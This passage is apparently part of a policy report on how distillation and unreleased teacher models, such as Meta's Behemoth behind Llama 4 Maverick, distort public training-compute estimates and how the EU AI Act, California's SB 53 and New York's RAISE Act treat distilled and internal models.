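Epoch's 2025 list contains 33 models that Epoch believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Scout and Maverick both fall below that threshold, so Llama 4 is on the list only because Meta disclosed Behemoth. If it hadn't, the largest recorded Llama 4 run would have been Scout's, at about a ninth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. An observer would have concluded that Meta had sharply reduced its training compute, although its largest run had grown by about 40%.

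Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) acknowledges that the database it uses excludes models that developers have never publicly revealed. It expects this to matter little for the largest models of any period, because they are likely to be publicly known. That assumption is reasonable for companies that sell or advertise their biggest models, but poor for a company that trains a large teacher without disclosing it.

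Claude 3.5 Opus is missing from Epoch's list, although Anthropic announced it and two separate reports claimed that the company trained it. Its size is unknown. Epoch guesses that Claude Opus 4 took three times as much compute as Claude Sonnet 4. If the same ratio held a generation earlier, 3.5 Opus would have taken about 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Behemoth. This estimate depends on other guesses, but it shows roughly how large a gap one unreleased model could leave.

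Even a released model enters the record late. The delay was probably about five months for GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI estimates that its training ended in September 2024.

### What to count for a student

The compute of Maverick's own run is also a poor guide to the compute needed to produce its abilities, because Behemoth's run contributed to them. When a developer builds on a pretrained model, Epoch's database counts that model's compute, so the figure for a model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 405B would include the compute used to train the original. Epoch's documentation has no equivalent rule for teachers. The figures for DeepSeek's small R1 students would therefore include the compute of the Qwen and Llama models they started from, but not R1's.

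There are several ways to include the teacher, and they give very different answers for Maverick.

| What is included | Total | Multiple of Maverick's own run |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick's own training | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 |
| Also extra passes through Behemoth, if a tenth of Maverick's tokens needed them | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 |
| Also every Behemoth pass that produced targets for Maverick | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.6 |
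| Also the rest of Behemoth's pretraining | 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 24 |

Which row to use depends on the question. The second row is closest to the compute Meta had to use for Maverick once it had decided to train Behemoth anyway, and the last row is closest to what a newcomer would need to reproduce Maverick from scratch.

But adding a teacher's full compute to its student's total gives poor estimates in other cases. If Behemoth taught Scout as well as Maverick, its compute would be counted twice. A tiny model trained on a few thousand of Behemoth's answers would have the same 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP added to its total as Maverick, although it learned far less. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its data, but leaves the question open.

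### Teaching mistaken for better algorithms

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one. The pretrained Maverick narrowly beat Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU and led by 61.2 to 53.5 on the mathematics test MATH. Counting only its own training, Maverick did this with a seventeenth of the older model's FLOP, less than nine months later. If the pretraining of Behemoth, its unreleased teacher, is included, Meta used 1.4 times as much compute as it did for Llama 3.1 405B, and the efficiency gain disappears.

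The real gain is somewhere between these extremes, because Maverick's newer data and mixture-of-experts design should have made training more efficient even without a teacher.

Scout is a rough comparison for Maverick because it shared Meta's new data and design. It scored 79.6 on MMLU, against 79.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. Epoch puts the training compute of a Llama 3 model of that size at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Scout matched the older model on this test with about two-thirds of the compute, a far smaller saving than Maverick's. This suggests that Maverick had some advantage beyond the general improvements. That advantage could be Behemoth's teaching or Maverick's much larger total number of parameters, which helps a model store facts. If Behemoth also taught Scout, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of teaching.

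The same ambiguity affects Meta's claim that the recipe behind Muse Spark could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. A tenth of Maverick's own run is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A tenth of the total with Behemoth is 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice what Maverick's own training took. Until Meta says which total it used, we can't tell whether the improvement in training methods is large or modest.

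Forecasters who use such ratios to predict how much compute the next company will need to reach a given level should therefore check whether the efficient model had a teacher. A company without access to a teacher may need much more compute than was used to train the student.

### A large run that never happened

When a student's compute is unknown, its good scores lead analysts to overestimate it. An analyst who had only Maverick's MMLU score and Llama 3.1 405B's compute would conclude that Maverick took around 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times the actual amount. Epoch would use many benchmarks and compare more models, so its error would probably be smaller, but its estimate would still be biased upward for any student that performs unusually well for its compute.

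Epoch tested the method by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2.

| Model | True compute | Estimated from scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

Three of these four estimates are too high, and the one for Qwen2.5 puts it above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ when its actual training compute was below. These overestimates don't show that the models had teachers. The curves will overestimate the compute of any model that trains more efficiently than the ones used to fit them, and distillation is one way to train more efficiently.

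The training compute figures for several well-known models are imputed, including GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵. Sonnet's figure can be checked against Amodei's statement that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A cost of $30 million would buy 15 million GPU-hours at $2 each, which at 35% utilisation gives about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about half the imputed figure, but well within the method's usual error. No comparable check exists for GPT-4o, so if OpenAI distilled it from a larger model, as Erdil thought likely, its true training compute could be much lower than the imputed figure.

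GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of how distillation could mislead estimates of training compute. Epoch gives no specific estimate for it but classifies it as above 10²⁵ FLOP, because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. If GPT-4.5 taught GPT-4.1, which is possible but unproven, GPT-4.1's good performance would be weak evidence of a large training run. The classification may still be right, because OpenAI seems to have built GPT-4.1 on a model it had already pretrained, and Epoch would count that model's compute.

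Imputation infers a model's size from its scores, so it can also underestimate large models that score poorly for their size. GPT-4.5, whose scores were disappointing for its size, appears on the list at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimates from sources including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that would be between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to nine times the imputed figure. The hardware estimate may be too high, since the GPUs may have stood idle during restarts. Imputation would also underestimate a teacher that its developer withheld for poor quality, if the teacher's scores leaked.

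### The share of research compute

Research compute limits how much training outsiders can have missed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on research compute with the cost of final training runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The dollar amounts for final runs are calculated from the percentages.

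| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs of released models | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |
| Everything else | about $4.5 billion | about $109 million | about $189 million |

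Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the number of operations a GPU performs in an hour at realistic utilisation and multiplying by the hourly price. They assume $1.50 to $3 an hour and repeat the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how uncertain the result is. They match each company's spending to the models it released a quarter later, because developers pay for a model months before they publish it.

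MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

OpenAI's total comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and a separate sum for research compute, without explaining the difference. If the labels are accurate, only about a sixth of what OpenAI called training compute went into the final runs of released models.

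Total spending on research compute was about four to ten times the cost of the final runs, and the compute for unreleased teachers must have come out of the rest. At $2 per GPU-hour, a GPT-4.5-sized run in the middle of Epoch's ranges, with 63,000 GPUs for 122 days, would cost about $370 million, so OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion could have paid for 12 such runs.

The true number must be far lower, because the remainder also pays for synthetic data, basic research and experiments at various scales, including tests of ideas before a large run, as well as full-size runs that failed. None of this work necessarily taught a released model anything. A company that abandoned a $300 million run because the model was bad would look the same in these accounts as one that spent the money on an excellent teacher.

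The remainder is also a smaller share of total FLOP than of total spending. Failed jobs, debugging and waiting between tests make experiments use GPUs less efficiently than a final run does, so the same spending buys fewer operations.

The limit doesn't hold for companies that learn from other companies' models. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If MiniMax trained on them, part of the compute behind its models was Anthropic's and is missing from MiniMax's own accounts. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works and skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, which could mean that Z.ai trained on Claude's answers or that the web is now full of them. Denain and Wu note that three companies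 are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

### How much a fleet can hide

The number of chips a developer has also limits the size of its hidden training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chip fleets of five developers from disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres. It measures them in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. The last column of the table shows how much computation each developer could have done with a quarter of its fleet in 100 days at 35% utilisation.

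| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Quarter of the fleet for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
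| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A quarter of OpenAI's fleet is a large but believable commitment for one training run, since the company divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025. Such a run would use 9 to 25 times as much compute as Behemoth's. By arithmetic alone, the whole fleet could have matched Behemoth's pretraining in about a day.

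OpenAI had much less room to hide a large training run in 2024. It had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If it had around 200,000 in the middle of 2024, GPT-4.5 alone, which OpenAI had to spread over several clusters, would have taken about a third of them. This also counts against the theory that OpenAI had secretly finished a larger GPT-5 by January 2025, because a second run of that size would have left few chips for ChatGPT and for experiments. By the end of 2025, a run like GPT-4.5's needed less than 4% of the fleet, so OpenAI could have hidden one much more easily.

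The number of GPUs a company has gives only an upper limit on the compute of a training run, and actual runs can use far less. Commenters on *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, an online discussion thread, calculated that Behemoth took only about 30% more compute than Llama 3.1 405B. One noted that Meta trained it on 32,000 GPUs but should have had at least 100,000 available. An analyst who assumed that Meta would use them all would have overestimated Behemoth's compute by a factor of about three.

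Google's chip fleet is the hardest for outsiders to check. It is among the largest, but Google divides it among DeepMind, cloud customers and older products such as recommendation systems, which is why the interval for DeepMind is so wide. Google is also the company that most openly says it has internal models it doesn't intend to release, so information about its fleet would be more useful than information about any other developer's.

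### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Epoch estimates that GPT-5's final training runs probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how far OpenAI departed from its usual scaling. Each earlier generation of GPT was roughly 100 times as large as the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. That would have taken OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024 almost three months at 35% utilisation. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's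 point of view.

Counting the compute of an unreleased or withdrawn teacher could change which model has the larger training total. If GPT-4.5 wrote training data for GPT-5, and its compute counted towards GPT-5's total, GPT-5's total would be larger than GPT-4.5's. No public evidence shows that this happened, but the claim that OpenAI used less compute for its better model is true only under the usual rule, which excludes teachers' compute.

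Epoch expected the decline to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that began at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total budget. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

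Growth in post-training compute also makes the main method of estimating training compute less accurate. The method counts parameters and tokens, which covers little beyond pretraining. That was accurate enough when post-training added 1%, but if post-training now uses as much compute as pretraining, the estimate misses half of the total.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet check the prediction about GPT-6. A September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary still lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the same page, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued, the largest run by September 2026 would have used over 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than six times as much as Grok 4's.

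Either growth slowed or the larger runs are missing from the record. Unreleased teachers can't be the main reason for the missing data, because outsiders also lack figures for models on public sale, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI says in a note to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

The usual methods of estimating training compute don't help much with these models. Developers no longer publish active parameters, token counts or GPU-hours for them. Epoch doesn't impute training compute for reasoning models, which now include almost all leading models, because they improve their scores by doing more computation when they answer. Estimates of size from factual recall, like Li's for GPT-5.5, give total parameters, but training compute depends on active parameters.

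Spending is the best remaining guide to training compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If half went to research, as in 2025, and a tenth of that to final training runs, as in 2024, OpenAI would spend $2.5 billion on final runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or three times the compute used to train Grok 4, shared among all the models OpenAI released. The other $22.5 billion of research compute would be enough to train many unreleased models as large as the released ones.

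These shares may have changed since then, and GPU prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so the figures are only rough. Denain and Wu expect better data if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX publish accounts when they list on a stock exchange. These would show the companies' spending on research compute, but probably not how much of it went into teachers.

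## How laws count distilled and unreleased models

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need the strictest oversight. Developers, unlike outside analysts, know their own compute figures, but they still need rules about which compute belongs to which model.

A compute threshold can fail to cover a capable distilled model, because part of the model's ability comes from computation used to train its teacher. A rule that applies on release can fail to cover the teacher, because the developer never releases it. A company that keeps a large model internal and sells a small one may therefore avoid duties that selling the large one would have triggered.

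### Which compute the EU counts

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally put a model in the lower tier if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

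The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

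For the upper tier, the general rule is that a provider counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The European Commission gives these examples.

| Provider counts | Provider need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning the model | Training a "parent" model used in distillation |
| Running a model to write non-public training text, including drafts that the developer discards | Running a model to write text that is publicly accessible |
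| Training any earlier weights that the new model starts from | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Evaluations, and experiments that only teach the researchers something |

The EU counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate training data for its student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher generates 100 answers and the provider keeps ten, the provider still counts the compute for all 100.

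The examples don't cover a teacher that only supplies soft targets for existing text. Under the general rule, those forward passes should count because they improve the student. Llama 4 Maverick's own training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, but adding every Behemoth pass that produced targets for it brings the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. A developer in Meta's position could argue that codistillation made those passes part of the teacher's training, which the Commission excludes. On that reading, a developer that distils while the teacher is still training would report far less compute than one that runs a finished teacher over the same text.

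A different rule applies when the student is built from the teacher's weights. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. If a developer deletes part of a teacher's network and uses distillation to restore the lost quality, the result would count as the same model as the teacher, with the teacher's compute. Maverick would count as a new model because it had its own pretraining run. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reads the rules more broadly, so that a distilled variant is general-purpose if the larger model it came from was. That reading is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of parent models when the student has its own weights.

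Compute above the threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the upper tier. The Act's test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the upper tier. This is the Act's main way to cover capable distilled models. But the Commission has to identify such a model first, because high benchmark scores don't yet oblige a provider to notify it. A provider can also argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, and a very large model with disappointing performance, such as Behemoth, would be a good candidate for that argument.

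### Whether the EU rules reach an internal teacher

The EU AI Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Read literally, these provisions do not cover a teacher model that never leaves the company.

The Act's preamble, as quoted in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The preamble's next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That sentence supports covering internal models but does not settle the question, because a preamble guides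 the interpretation of a law and does not create duties by itself.

The European Commission adopted the first idea in its guidelines. It counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Teaching a student model is probably better seen as part of developing the student than as essential for providing the service, because the developer can switch the teacher off once training ends and the service continues. One could still argue that teaching is essential because the student would be a worse product without it. The case for coverage is stronger if the teacher also writes code for the live service or monitors customers' requests.

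Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, regards it as an open question whether the Act covers internal models, but finds several ways it could. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service "for own use in the Union", and he thinks this could include a system that a developer gives to staff in its European offices. The phrase covers AI systems, which are models with an interface or other components attached, but not bare models. He also finds that EU product rules define commercial activity broadly enough to include use in the supplier's own business. However, the Act exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as development work before a model goes into service. A teacher model that runs only in an American data centre and only produces training targets is about the hardest case for his argument.

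The duty to notify depends partly on the developer's plans. The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's compute before the large pretraining run starts, and to notify it then if the total will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. It describes this duty for companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. The Commission should therefore hear about a large model that a company plans to sell in the EU, even if the company later cancels it, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it may never hear about a model meant from the start only as a teacher for smaller models.

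### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition mentions neither synthetic data nor distillation, so the computation used to run a teacher model for its student appears not to count.

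SB 53 depends less on release than the AI Act does. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, and a large frontier developer if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are broadly risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. Pistillo notes that the law expressly requires the developer to assess and manage such risks from internal use of its frontier models. It must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a further report.

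SB 53 covers an unreleased teacher model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the company uses it internally. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal models a developer must disclose. A developer could summarize the teacher's risks without naming the products distilled from it.

### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of these, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

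This approach does not require adding up compute, because the student's legal status follows from its teacher's. It applies whether or not the developer released the teacher, and it covers companies that train on another company's outputs. However, the definition leaves out teachers the same size as their students, which are now common, and probably teachers that only grade answers during reinforcement learning.

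Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is uncertain whether the distillation clause survived the amendments, since California's definition has no such clause. Other duties are similar to California's, including publishing a safety framework. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Charnock and colleagues list the act among the laws that require confidential reports to regulators about internal use.

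### A worked case

Suppose a company with billions of dollars in revenue does business in all three places. It trains a teacher model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses it only to train other models and never releases it. It sells a student model whose own training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These training figures are close to those for Behemoth and Maverick.

| Law | Teacher: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, unreleased | Student: 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on sale |
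|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably nothing. If internal use counts as placing it on the market, notification and all the systemic-risk duties | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary. Systemic-risk duties only if the teacher's passes take it over 10²⁵ or the Commission designates it |
| SB 53 | Nothing, because it is below 10²⁶ | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | Nothing, because it is below 10²⁶ | Nothing, even with the distillation clause, because the teacher is not a frontier model |

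Whether the student crosses the EU threshold depends on how the company distilled it. If the teacher supplied soft targets for as many tokens as it was trained on, its forward passes would add a third of the teacher's training compute, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the student's total to about 2 × 10²⁵. The student would cross the threshold once the teacher had processed about 42% of that many tokens. If the teacher only wrote a few billion tokens of example answers, the added compute would be negligible.

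The EU summary is also the only document here from which the public might learn that a teacher model exists. Anthropic used its summary to disclose that unreleased models had written some of Opus 5's training data, but the summary wouldn't include the teacher's size.

Now multiply both figures by ten. The teacher, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is as large as the largest training run on public record.

| Law | Teacher: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, unreleased | Student: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on sale |
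|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | As before | Notification and all the systemic-risk duties, as well as the basic ones |
| SB 53 | A published framework that covers the model, assessments of risk from internal use, and regular summaries to the state. No release report | Nothing, because it is below 10²⁶ |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework and incident reports, under rules similar to California's | With the distillation clause, the duties of a frontier model. Without it, nothing |

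At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, the larger student would cost about $48 million to train, far above New York's $5 million minimum. If the clause is gone, New York and California would both regulate the teacher but not the student, while the EU would regulate the student and probably not the teacher.

The EU might still learn about the teacher from a report on the student. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, must write a report on each model with systemic risk. According to Pistillo, the report must outline how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months, including any part other AI models will play. That could reveal a teacher the company plans to keep using, but not necessarily one it has finished using.

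### How many released models will cross the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning projected that AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided that compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

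| Threshold | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of regulated models could differ from these counts. Kumar and Manning note that some models may be sold only outside the EU and the United States, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify a large model could also acquire duties.

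The forecast excludes unreleased teacher models by design. Training them must use part of the other 60% to 70% of compute, which also covers serving, experiments and synthetic data. The exclusion matters little for the EU if its rules apply only to released models, but California's rules also cover internal models, so its regulators may have more models to oversee than the forecast includes.

Distillation could also make the forecast too high. If developers put more of their budgets into teacher models and sell small student models, fewer released models will exceed a fixed threshold. The pattern of 2017 to 2023 mostly predates that strategy. The 40% share also looks high for a company like OpenAI, which Denain and Wu estimate used less than 10% of its research compute on the final runs of released models in 2024.

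Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. This would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, but regulators would need to know how much compute the largest run used. If the largest known run used 10²⁶ FLOP, they would set the threshold at 10²⁵. But if an undisclosed teacher model had used 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold should be 5 × 10²⁵, and the rule would cover models it was meant to exclude.

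### Objections to counting the teacher

Adding a teacher's training compute to its student's total counts the same compute more than once when the teacher has several students. This matters little in law, because each total only helps to classify one model and no law adds the totals together. The more serious problem is that even a tiny student would inherit its teacher's presumption of systemic risk under EU law. The EU avoids this by counting only the compute used to run the teacher for the student. A minimum cost like the one in New York's bill also avoids it.

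Another objection is that developers can't reliably measure even that work. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the European Commission to drop synthetic data from the count. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mixture, and that isolating the compute behind the part they do use is technically infeasible. The Commission kept the requirement. The count also includes discarded text, so a developer can record the compute for the whole job without tracing which parts it used. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

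A company that trains on another firm's outputs has a harder time estimating the compute, since it doesn't know how large the teacher is. The submission makes a similar point about companies that modify someone else's model, because the original developer has to disclose its training compute only to the authorities. For distillation, a rough guess is usually good enough. If a company collected 100 billion tokens from a teacher with a trillion active parameters, generating them took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 7% of the compute used in the smaller student's own training, well within the permitted error.

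The same calculation shows a weakness in the EU's method. Text from a strong teacher can greatly improve a student while adding almost nothing to its compute, so counting the teacher's work catches large-scale use of soft targets but misses forms of distillation that use less compute. The submission's preferred remedy is to test capabilities directly, with compute as a stopgap. It also asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would remove the presumption from the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP teacher and both students in the worked case.

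Some developers also object to repeating safety work for a student that is weaker than its teacher. According to the submission, a draft of the Code of Practice would have excused a student from repeating the safety process if it scored no higher than a teacher that had already been through it. But the teacher had to be on the market, so a student with an unreleased teacher would not have qualified.

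Capability tests suit released students because regulators can query them as any customer can. The tests are less useful for an unreleased teacher, because a regulator can't test a model it doesn't know exists. Training compute is a more useful measure for the teacher, since the developer can estimate it before training begins and a law can require the developer to report it.
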